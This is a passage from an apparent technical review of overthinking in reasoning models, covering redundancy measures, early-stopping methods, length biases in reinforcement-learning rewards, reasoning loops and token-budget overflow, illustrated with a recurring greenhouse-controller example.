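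Scalena and colleagues remove this effect by dropping every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The turning points above come from the traces that remained, so easy questions can't be the whole explanation.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, keep the easy questions and include a cut before the first step. They sampled 16 traces per question from six models, on math, science and programming, then generated 16 answers at every cut and measured the share that were correct. On average, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. The share of tokens after that cut was 79% on MATH-500 and 57% on AIME. Two traces by the same model on the same question differed in this share by 20 percentage points on average.

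### Cutting without the answer key

Computing k* requires the correct answer, because k* is the earliest cut that produces it. Software that has to stop a running model does not have that answer, and cuts made without it reduce accuracy more.

*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut traces at points where the model was unsure of its next token. This removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6%. *CALM* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model on olympiad problems. The model got 46.0% right when it stopped as soon as its consecutive trial answers agreed, compared with 56.4% with full traces.

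Stopping a model when it repeats an answer can cut the trace too early. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 once two consecutive steps ended with the same number. The rule removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result before the final calculation. Min and colleagues applied a similar rule to completed traces, stopping at three identical trial answers in a row. The answer at that point was wrong 64% of the time, and in 55% of those cases the model corrected itself later in the full trace.

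Programming tasks seem to allow more cutting. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), removing about half of each stored trace did not significantly change accuracy on two benchmarks. The baseline was a new answer generated from the full trace rather than the model's original answer. Generating an answer again can change whether it is correct even when nothing has been cut, so a study that uses the original answer as its baseline mixes this effect with the effect of cutting.

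Hindsight also makes checking look more wasteful than it is. Suppose a model checks its result in ten traces, and the check confirms a correct result nine times and catches an error once. In the nine traces, k* comes before the check, so this measure counts those checks as redundant. It counts only the tenth as necessary, because k* comes after the check in that trace. But there was no way to tell in advance which check would catch an error. Whether to keep the checks depends on how much compute they take and how much harm an uncorrected error would do.

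### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that a model can keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker appears, although the forced-answer test depends on the model stopping there. They inserted the marker partway through traces from four models, at points chosen by two existing stopping methods. Sometimes the model went on reasoning in the part of its output meant for the answer, and later wrote a second marker itself. They call this spurious termination.

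Averaged over five benchmarks, it occurred in 1.3% (Qwen3-14B) to 33.9% (QwQ-32B) of runs, depending on the model and the stopping method. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, it never occurred when the model ended its reasoning by itself, was rare when the cut removed less than a fifth of the trace, and occurred in about 40% of runs when the cut removed more than nine-tenths. In a long trace, a k* of 1 means a cut of more than nine-tenths.

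For QwQ-32B, the reasoning that disappeared from the trace largely reappeared in the answer:

| When the reasoning phase ends | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the model ends it | 83.1% | 4,868 | 636 | 5,504 |
| When a trial answer is confident | 83.2% | 2,707 | 2,282 | 4,989 |
| When trial answers agree | 84.2% | 2,092 | 2,055 | 4,147 |
| Before it begins | 79.7% | 0 | 4,794 | 4,794 |

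Stopping at a confident trial answer removed 44% of the reasoning tokens but only 9% of all output tokens. With no reasoning phase, QwQ-32B lost only 3.4 points of accuracy, but it may still have reasoned in its answers, where it wrote 4,794 tokens, almost as many as it normally uses for reasoning.

The continued reasoning helped the model answer correctly. Koh and colleagues suppressed it by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker. In 99 of R1-Distill-14B's MATH-500 runs with spurious termination, this cut the average answer from 1,678 tokens to 777, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%.

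*OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that models differ in whether they work on the problem in the answer as well as in the trace. Given a polynomial multiplication, R1-Distill-7B only recalled the method in its trace and did the multiplication in the answer. When instructed to give only a final answer, gpt-oss-20b did so even if its trace was cut very early.

A model may keep reasoning after its trace is cut, and how much this distorts a forced-answer test depends on how the researchers request the answer. Scalena and colleagues write the start of the final-answer line themselves, which leaves the model little room to continue reasoning. A looser request can make a short opening seem sufficient when the model did some of the necessary work after the cut.

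### When more reasoning spoils a right answer

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, where the model keeps its correct answer and the extra text is at worst wasteful, from harmful overthinking, where an answer forced partway through the trace was correct but the final answer is wrong. Because ρ covers only traces that end correctly, it leaves out every harmful case.

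On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the harmful rate was 22% of questions for Qwen3 and 20% for InternS1. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, it was 33% for both. Always stopping at the first correct forced answer would have raised Qwen3's accuracy from 56% to 78% on GPQA and from 58% to 92% on AIME.

No real system could cut a trace at the first correct answer, since finding that point requires the answer key. Some of those answers are also probably lucky guesses. A GPQA trace from Qwen3 has about 125 steps, so a model that wavers between four options has many chances to name the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their image-based tests, harmful cases were about twice as common on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones, while guessing should produce the opposite pattern. That is a good argument against guessing as the main cause,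 but it doesn't show how many of the GPQA cases were guesses.

Guan and colleagues generate 16 answers at each cut to avoid relying on a single lucky one. Accuracy at the end of the trace was still 9 percentage points below its highest value on average, with a gap of 17 points on GPQA and under 2 on MATH-500. Even these gaps probably overstate the harm from continuing to reason, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. At a true accuracy of 70%, a measurement from 16 answers has a standard error of about 11 points. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged.

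Some of the harm comes from re-analysis. Caldarella and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors that followed the last correct forced answer in traces about images. Logical errors and misreadings of the image were the main causes, and calculation errors were never the largest category. In one trace, the model correctly counts six missing bricks, then goes back to the same picture, misreads it and changes its answer to five.

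Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model can move from a right answer to a wrong one and back, so stopping early may leave it with the wrong one.

### Unfinished, wrong or long

A low number of correct answers per token can have several causes, and Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a formula that separates them. It needs no access to the trace:

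correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × completion rate × accuracy of completed runs ÷ mean tokens per run

Kaiser and colleagues distinguish three limits: context limits, where runs reach the output budget and the completion rate falls; logic limits, where the model reasons badly and the accuracy of completed runs falls; and verbosity limits, where the model writes a lot and the mean number of tokens rises.

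Three greenhouse controllers could each produce 0.7 correct commands per 1,000 tokens for different reasons. The first uses 1,000 tokens per call and runs out of its token budget in 30% of calls, but is right in the rest. The second also uses 1,000 tokens per call and always finishes, but 30% of its commands are wrong. The third is always right but uses about 1,430 tokens per call. Cutting unnecessary text could fix the third controller but not the second. It might also help the first if unnecessary text is filling its budget, but correct commands per 1,000 tokens can't show whether that is the case.

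Kaiser and colleagues tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a benchmark that requires models to track several people's changing attributes. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 76% and 75%, but o4-mini gave 2.3 times as many correct answers per token. Gemini was usually right when it finished, and it did worse than OpenAI's o3 mainly because some of its runs reached the token limit. Many other models finished without being especially wordy but did worse because their answers were wrong.

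Runs can also be long because the task is large, so Kaiser and colleagues divide the number of tokens by the amount of work each problem requires. For CogniLoad, they count the conditions a solver has to check and the updates it has to apply. The models used between 13.7 and 127 tokens per unit of work, but this ratio doesn't measure whether the text repeats itself. For visible traces, Kaiser and colleagues add a compression test, since repetitive text compresses more. Like the n-gram rules, this test detects repeated wording rather than repeated analysis.

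### Why the shares are so far apart

The text after k* can include repeats, but it can also include a first check, a second method, an abandoned idea or the written derivation of an answer the model could already give. Zhang and colleagues describe a common pattern, which they call Explorer, in which a model finds the correct answer early and then explores alternatives. All of that exploration comes after k*, and it may contain little repetition.

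Repeats can also come before k*. If the greenhouse controller lists its ten readings three times before first adding them up, the extra lists are repetition, but they count under ρ as part of the necessary opening. The repeated share of a trace can therefore be larger or smaller than the share after k*.

Part of the gap arises because Li and colleagues included wrong and unfinished traces, and used puzzles and planning problems that usually require a search. ARBOR also undercounts repetition, but the rough correction raised the share only to about 6%. The tasks don't fully explain the gap either, because Scalena and colleagues' benchmarks included ZebraLogic, the source of Li and colleagues' logic puzzles. On every benchmark, an average of at least 32% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens came after the turning point, while ARBOR labeled 4.4% of Qwen3-8B's tokens on the ZebraLogic puzzles as repetition.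 The models differ, but most of a gap that large probably comes from unnecessary text that doesn't repeat earlier text.

Which measurement to use depends on the question:

| Question | Measurement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model have answered correctly from less text? | redundancy ratio | a correct trace, the right answer and a forced answer at each cut |
| How long did it continue after first reaching its own answer? | first match with the final answer | a finished trace and a forced answer at each cut |
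| Did continuing spoil a right answer? | harmful rate | the right answer and a forced answer at each cut |
| Was the run unfinished, wrong or long? | efficiency formula | completion, correctness and token counts, but no trace |
| Did the model repeat its analysis? | step labels | the text of the trace and a record of what it has established |

The greenhouse operator can find out how low the output budget can go by cutting traces short and forcing the model to answer, preferably at cuts chosen without the answer key. To find out whether the model keeps going over the same ten sensors, the operator needs to label the steps in each trace, including those that only restate earlier ones. Using both methods on the same traces would show how much of the unnecessary text is repetition. This share can't be found by subtracting one published figure from another, because the figures come from different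 models and tasks and use different definitions.

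## Why models return to input they have already analysed

Researchers have proposed several causes of re-analysis, and more than one may contribute to it in the same trace. Training may do nothing to discourage it. The model may repeat something because that is easier than finding the next step. The prompt may affect how often the model checks its work. Going back to the input may also help, at least the first time.

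### A reward that counts only correctness

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores the final answers, usually only on whether they are correct, and training makes the text of the better attempts more likely. A greenhouse controller gets the same reward whether it works out the mean once or five times, if it sets the fan to 60% either way.

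In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai and colleagues argue that such a reward makes overthinking optimal, and they offer a theorem. They assume that a problem takes K successful steps to solve. At each point, the model does one of three things:

- It tries to advance, which succeeds with probability p and adds one to the count of successes.
- It idles, for example by restating a result or checking it again, which adds nothing.
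- It stops and answers, and the answer is correct if the count has reached K.

Training maximizes

J = P(correct answer) − λ × E[T]

where E[T] is the average number of steps and λ is the price of a step. If the reward ignores length, λ is 0. The theorem states that in this case no model with a finite average number of steps is optimal.

The proof starts with any model that stops after a finite average number of steps. If the model has made M attempts to advance, the chance that all of them failed is (1 − p)ᴹ, so it is sometimes wrong. A second model copies the first but keeps trying whenever the first would have stopped too soon. The second model always succeeds eventually, so the first was not optimal.

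However, the second model can also have a finite average length, because it can stop as soon as it has K successes. If K is 2 and p is 0.8, a model that advances until it has two successes needs 2.5 attempts on average and is always right, which contradicts the theorem as stated. The error is in the term (1 − p)ᴹ, which is correct only if the stopping point does not depend on the results of the attempts.

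The theorem holds for a model that can't tell whether its attempts have succeeded. With the same K and p, such a model is right 64% of the time if it always makes two attempts, 90% with three, 97% with four and 99% with five. Each further attempt raises accuracy a little and is not penalized, so there is no best place to stop. Taken literally, this means the optimal model never stops and so never answers. Real models are somewhere in between, because they often recognize a correct result but not reliably. The argument therefore depends on the model's uncertainty as well as on the reward.

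Even then, it gives a reason for further attempts to advance, whereas most re-analysis would count as idling. When λ is 0, idle steps aren't penalised, but they don't increase the reward either. A reward that doesn't depend on length can explain why training fails to remove a fifth pass over the sensors, but not why the model makes one.

Zhai and colleagues also assume that a model can't lose progress it has made, but Caldarella and colleagues found that continuing often turned a right answer into a wrong one. If each extra step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling a correct answer, a hundred extra steps would lower the average reward by about 10%, and a reward for correctness alone would favor stopping. Five extra steps would lower the average reward by only half a percent, so the pressure to avoid short repeats would be weak. Extra steps can also correct wrong answers, so whether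 the reward favors stopping or continuing depends on which happens more often.

Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's reasoning traces on MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 93% of traces in the third and fourth shortest groups but only 44% in the longest. R1-Distill-7B's accuracy fell from a peak of 91% to 24% in the longest group, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right in 84% of its longest traces. These drops don't show that the extra length caused the errors, because hard problems lead to both longer traces and more errors.

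The four models were trained differently, but according to Zhai and colleagues, all of their training derived from rewards that ignore length. All four had high redundancy ratios. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because the study included no model trained with a different reward. A more direct test is to add a length penalty to the reward and see what disappears from the traces.

### A weaker penalty for long wrong answers

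Some training algorithms also treat long and short answers differently by accident. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO then divides by the number of tokens in the answer, so each token of a long answer gets a smaller adjustment. Suppose the greenhouse controller produces two right answers and two wrong ones, scored 1 and 0:

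| Answer | Advantage | Tokens | Adjustment per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | +1 | 200 | +0.005 |
| Right, long | +1 | 2,000 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | −1 | 200 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 2,000 | −0.0005 |

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, divides each response's training signal by the response's length. This favors shorter responses among correct answers but weakens the penalty on long wrong ones. If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens is discouraged only a tenth as much. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and suggested that it might partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses kept growing during training. They found the same division by length in several open-source implementations of PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, although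 PPO's objective doesn't include it.

Two experiments suggest the effect is real. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of another training method. The version that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from right answers. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 grade-school problems early and late in GRPO training. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens on average, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295, as predicted. This 5% increase is small, though, and these answers are much shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

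The bias also doesn't explain redundancy in correct traces well, because it favors shorter traces when the answer is correct. Patterns learned from problems the model fails could carry over to problems it solves, since the model writes its reasoning before the answer is graded, but neither experiment tested this.

Later algorithms change the weighting. DAPO, for example, gives every token in the group equal weight, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets ten times the total penalty of one with 200. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), such changes remove only part of the bias toward length.

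### Getting stuck at a hard step

Loops are the extreme case, and researchers have reproduced them under controlled conditions. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on AIME problems at several temperatures. Temperature controls how readily a model picks a token other than the most likely one, and at temperature 0 it never does.

Every model looped at low temperature, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose. An operator who sets the temperature to 0 so that the same readings always produce the same command may therefore make loops more likely.

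At temperature 0, larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of responses, the 7B version in 49% and the 32B version in 37%. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate the traces of a stronger "teacher" model, could loop far more than their teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses and the 7B version in 10%, compared with 4% for their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned the teacher's behavior perfectly would loop at the same rate, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

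Harder problems usually caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it in plain text, and they did this more often on problems they could solve.

Pipis and colleagues tested whether the text already written forces a model to loop. They cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's trace for the problem about pairing twelve letters just before the final loop, then had the student and its teacher each continue it five times at temperature 0. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check them for key ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one such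 idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's. The student seems to have repeated itself because it could rarely work out how to proceed.

Pipis and colleagues isolated this mechanism in a path-finding task. A start point leads to a junction with five paths, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt gives all the connections and the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

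Jumping back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the junction is hard because the model must work out which of the five leads to the goal. In the training data, the probability of going forward is 0.7 and that of jumping back is 0.3. A model that can't tell the paths apart splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14, so jumping back becomes the most likely move. At temperature 0, the model jumps back every time it reaches the junction. With only two paths, each would get 0.35 and the model would go forward.

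A small language model trained from scratch on this task behaved much as predicted. At temperature 0, it often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while picking a path at random would have reached it in 20%. The loops almost disappeared when the paths were shorter, which made the choice easier to learn.

A higher temperature broke the loops, but the model still had not learned the right path. In a version of the task where the training walks also explored wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Real student models also produced longer traces than their teacher, even at temperatures where loops had largely disappeared.

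By analogy, the greenhouse controller can always add up the ten readings again, and doing so is easy. If two rules conflict and the model can't work out which takes priority, going back to the readings may be the most likely continuation. No one has tested this on a controller, but it would explain why re-analysis might cluster around difficult decisions rather than spread evenly over a trace.

### Making the same wrong choice again

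A model can also loop when no step is especially hard. In another trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B has to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It derives conditions, makes a mistake and reaches a contradiction. It then starts again and repeats the same steps, including the mistake, several times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by changing the path-finding task so that the training walks took the five paths at random and returned to the start only after a dead end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off and tended to be off in the same direction each time it returned to the junction. At temperature 0, it therefore took the same path repeatedly, visiting its most-used path 11.8 times on average and reaching the goal in 44% of cases. At higher temperatures, it reached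 the goal in about 99%.

The model's second-ranked path was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Copying its earlier choice can't explain this, because the model never took its second-ranked path at temperature 0. When the training walks favored paths the walker had not yet visited, the loops disappeared and accuracy at temperature 0 rose to 100%.

### Two kinds of loop and what comes before them

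In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues studied loops using LoopBench, a set of 700 problems they designed to cause looping. Three of its seven task types require long calculations, such as square roots to many decimal places. The other four are puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes, that require keeping track of a changing state or a chain of dependencies. The model is instructed not to skip any steps, which probably raises the rate of looping.

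The researchers distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Numerical loops occurred in all kinds of models, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. The base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not yet been trained to reason, had statement loops in 2% of cases, compared with 10% for the reasoning version. Numerical loops occurred in 21% of cases for the base version and 19% for the reasoning version. Pipis and colleagues likewise found that some ordinary chat models hardly looped, while reasoning models built from the same family looped often.

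Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating the two kinds of loop resolves much of the conflict:

| Family | Size | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B | 17% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 14B | 19% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 19% | 10% |
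| Qwen3 | 14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 26% | 4% |

Within both families, statement loops become rarer as the models get larger. Numerical loops show no such trend, and in Qwen3 they become more common. The differences between families are larger than either effect of model size. Distillation doesn't always lead to frequent loops. The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped in only 15% of cases overall.

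Statement loops usually followed a period of reflection in which the model could neither solve the problem nor give up, and wrote sentence after sentence beginning with words like "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues compared 50 responses that looped with 50 that did not, and found that such words were most frequent, and received the most attention from the model, just before the repetition began.

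The models' internal activity also changed before their text started repeating. A detector monitoring this activity typically gave a warning about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began. It caught 64% to 76% of loops, depending on the model, but raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses.

Duan and colleagues conclude that the burst of reflection causes the loop. Their evidence shows that the burst comes first, but the model being stuck could cause both. Blocking the reflective words and checking whether the loops still occurred would help distinguish these explanations.

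Once a loop has started, it tends to reinforce itself. The model attends mostly to the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, so when the recent tokens are all repeats, they shape the next token. Pipis and colleagues showed that a few looping examples in the training data are enough to cause this. When one in a thousand training walks did nothing but loop, the model behaved normally at first, but after it had returned to the start several times, the probability that it would do so again rose toward 1.

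### Longer prompts can shorten the trace

A longer or noisier prompt might be expected to lengthen the trace, because there is more to go over. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found the opposite. They gave five models the same problems alone and in other contexts: after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated problem in the same chat, or together with a second problem. The Shakespeare text was 64,000 tokens long, and the prompt labeled it as old data. These are the results for olympiad-level mathematics:

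| Model | Reasoning tokens: alone | Reasoning tokens: after Shakespeare | Accuracy: alone | Accuracy: after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

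The largest reduction was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on science questions that followed an unrelated problem. The few exceptions included Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote 3% more on olympiad problems in the second turn of a chat, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, which gave longer responses in all three contexts.

Most of the reduction in trace length came after the model's first answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B reached a first candidate answer after 797 tokens when given the problem alone and after 698 when text by Shakespeare preceded it. The rest of the trace shrank much more, from about 2,620 tokens to 1,680. In the shorter traces, the model was more likely to stop after stating an answer and less likely to start another check.

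Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the unrelated text itself made traces end sooner, or whether something in the reasoning did. They removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model write them again with different amounts of unrelated text in the prompt. With no unrelated text, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it did so in 46%, and "Wait" appeared half as often. Since the reasoning before the removed tokens was identical, the context must have caused the difference.

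The added text also raised the model's stated confidence. When asked to rate its confidence partway through, Qwen3-32B gave the highest rating to 62% of the traces it had written without extra text. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added to the prompt, it gave the highest rating to 90% of the same traces. This fits the idea that a model keeps checking because it is unsure whether it has finished, although the experiment doesn't show that the higher confidence made the model stop earlier.

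Some of the missing checks had been useful. In two models that the researchers studied more closely, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. They also took the shortened olympiad traces and added an instruction to check everything again. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with Shakespeare removed.

Leaving old logs in a controller's prompt may therefore reduce checking instead of causing re-analysis. Noisy input may not have the same effect. Rodionov and colleagues chose Shakespeare because it is so obviously irrelevant that a model wouldn't try to use it. Lemmas from olympiad mathematics also shortened the traces, but the researchers didn't test information that the model needed. A sensor that contradicts its neighbors is part of the problem the model has to solve, and could well make the model go back to the readings.

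### When restating the input helps

Many reasoning traces begin by restating the question. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 71–86% of traces from three open-weight models did so on grade-school math problems. In the model they studied most closely, the restatement averaged 219 tokens. That length is approximate because they trained their detector to recognize whether a trace opens with a restatement, not where it ends.

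Traces with a restatement were right 64% of the time, compared with 57% for those without one, but the two groups may have contained problems of different difficulty. Hao and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on worked solutions that were nearly identical except for whether they began by restating the question. The restatement added an average of 39 tokens. On new problems of the same kind, it raised accuracy from 90.8% to 94.2% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 90.3% to 93.1% for Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 80.5% to 78.2% for a distilled Llama model.

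Another experiment, by Hao and colleagues, comes closer to re-analysis. They took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them in half and let the model continue, either directly or after a phrase about looking back at the question. Adding the phrase raised accuracy from 15.9% to 26.2% for the distilled Llama model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B. It made no difference for Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been trained to reason.

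This shows that going back to the question can correct a trace that has gone wrong. The researchers selected only failures, so the test can't show whether going back would turn a right answer into a wrong one in a trace that was going well. They also didn't compare the phrase with a neutral interruption of the same length in this test, so some of the gain may have come from the interruption itself.

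A second copy of the input can also go in the prompt, as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Without reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated content. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 combinations, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22.

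One would expect this if the first restatement in a trace already serves as a second copy of the input. But a model may keep restating the input out of habit, even when the prompt already contains it twice. Leviathan and colleagues propose training a reasoning model on repeated prompts to see whether it learns to stop.

The effect also depends on what is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question and found that this neither helped nor harmed performance. This makes sense if the question comes last, since it is the earlier material that gains from a second copy.

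Repeating a prompt more than once can help a model find an item in a list. When Leviathan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th, repeating the prompt once raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%. On this task and a similar one, three copies of the prompt often did substantially better than two. A controller picking out particular sensors from a long list faces a similar task, so restating the readings a second time may help. But the models in these tests answered without reasoning, and the result doesn't justify calculating the same mean again.

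### Which causes have experimental support

| Proposed cause | What experiments show | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A reward that ignores length | Redundancy is high in four models that share it, but there was no comparison model | That the reward causes re-analysis |
| Division by length in GRPO | Wrong answers become slightly longer | That the added text is repetition |
| A hard step next to an easy one | This produces loops in a small model trained on an artificial task | That it also explains loops and milder re-analysis in large models |
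| A burst of reflection | It comes before statement loops | That it causes them |
| Surrounding text | Unrelated text makes a model stop sooner and check less | That confusing but relevant input has the opposite effect |
| Usefulness of restating | One restatement at the start can improve accuracy, and looking back can rescue a failed trace | That models restate their input for this reason, or that later repeats help |

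Only the loop studies measured repetition directly. The other experiments measured length, accuracy or how often particular words appeared. The causes of ordinary re-analysis, such as a controller's third pass over the same ten sensors, are therefore less certain than the causes of loops.

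## When reasoning uses the whole budget and no answer appears

In the greenhouse example, the run that never stops uses ten times as much reasoning as the run with one pass and returns no command. Real models also fail this way, some of them often. The right response depends on whether the model was still making progress when its budget ran out.

### What counts as an overflow

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, define overflow formally. Let B be the output budget and y the model's whole output, which consists of a reasoning trace yᵣ followed by an answer yₐ. If |y| stands for the number of tokens in y, a run overflows when

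|y| = B, |yᵣ| = B and |yₐ| = 0

The trace fills the budget and the answer is empty.

An answer that is cut short differs from an overflow because it can leave some usable output. Suppose the greenhouse controller finishes reasoning at token 4,060 of 4,096 and writes the first 36 tokens of a 60-token command. A strict parser still rejects the output, and the provider still charges for 4,096 tokens. But the fragment may already include the fan setting, and 24 more tokens would have completed the command. After an overflow there is no fragment, and you can't tell from the token count whether the model would have finished with 24 more tokens, with 24,000 more or not at all.

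The unfinished trace may well contain the right answer, as line 2 of the greenhouse trace does. Twist and colleagues don't search such traces for it, because they can be hard to read and the model has not yet started its answer.

A model can also stop on its own without closing the trace. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports both this failure and overflow in Olmo-3-7B. The program gets no answer either way, but only an overflow uses up the budget, so the token count distinguishes the two. A larger budget can't help if the model stopped on its own.

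Sometimes the software receives unfinished reasoning instead of an empty answer, which can be worse. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, reports that after an overflow the service returned the unfinished reasoning as ordinary text, without the label that marks it as reasoning. A controller that requires complete JSON would reject this text, but one that searches the output for a number might act on a number it finds there.

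### Overflow with a large budget

Twist and colleagues tested seven open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of programming tasks with a budget of 32,000 tokens. Each model tried each task once, for a total of about 26,500 runs.

| Benchmark | Task | Number of tasks | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | write a short function | 542 | generally rare, but 27.7% for OpenReason-7B |
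| BigCodeBench | write practical code that uses libraries | 1,140 | generally lower than on the two contest benchmarks |
| LiveCodeBench | solve recent contest problems | 342 | substantial for several models |
| CodeContests | solve contest problems | 165 | substantial for several models |
| CRUX-Output | predict what a short function returns | 800 | low for most models |
| CRUX-Input | find an input that produces a given result | 800 | high for three of the seven models |

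On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the runs overflowed. Three models overflowed often even on CRUX-Input, where the answers are short. Twist and colleagues think the difficulty of the problem matters more than the length of the program a model has to write, because some tasks can lead to a long search. The two CRUX benchmarks fit this explanation, since a model can predict a result by following the function forwards, but to find an input it has to work backwards and may have many candidates to try.

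Overflow also depended on the model. Llama-R1-8B and CodeReason-7B had the highest average rates, and Qwen3-8B overflowed on an average of 21.4% of tasks across the six benchmarks. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate fell sharply on every benchmark as model size rose from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest model almost never overflowed outside the contest problems. This is the study's only comparison of model sizes within a family.

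Overflows increase the number of tokens used per correct answer. Llama-R1-8B wrote about 15,000 tokens per task and solved about 29% of tasks, which would suggest about 52,000 tokens per correct answer. Twist and colleagues report about 300,000 because they calculate the figure for each benchmark and then average, so the benchmarks on which the model rarely succeeds raise the average the most. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B needed 8,100 tokens per correct answer instead of 32,000. But reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 25 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests.

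### How many overflows are loops

To find loops, Twist and colleagues take the last 64 characters of a trace and search backwards for the previous place the same string appears. The distance between the two is the candidate length of one cycle. They then follow the pattern backwards until the repetition stops, and count it as a loop if the repeated stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles.

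This rule detects long cycles well, while the 30-gram rule of Pipis and colleagues tends to miss them. If the greenhouse controller copied its 250-token pass word for word until the budget ran out, the new rule would report a loop after three copies of a cycle of perhaps 1,000 characters. It is slower to detect short phrases. "Wait, the fan." would have to appear more than 130 times in a row, compared with about 25 times for the 30-gram rule. The new rule also misses an analysis that the model rewords each time.

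The detector found a loop in 94% of the overflowed runs. The share was between 85% and 100% for six of the models and 62% for OLMo3-7B. Among runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer, 99% had no detected loop.

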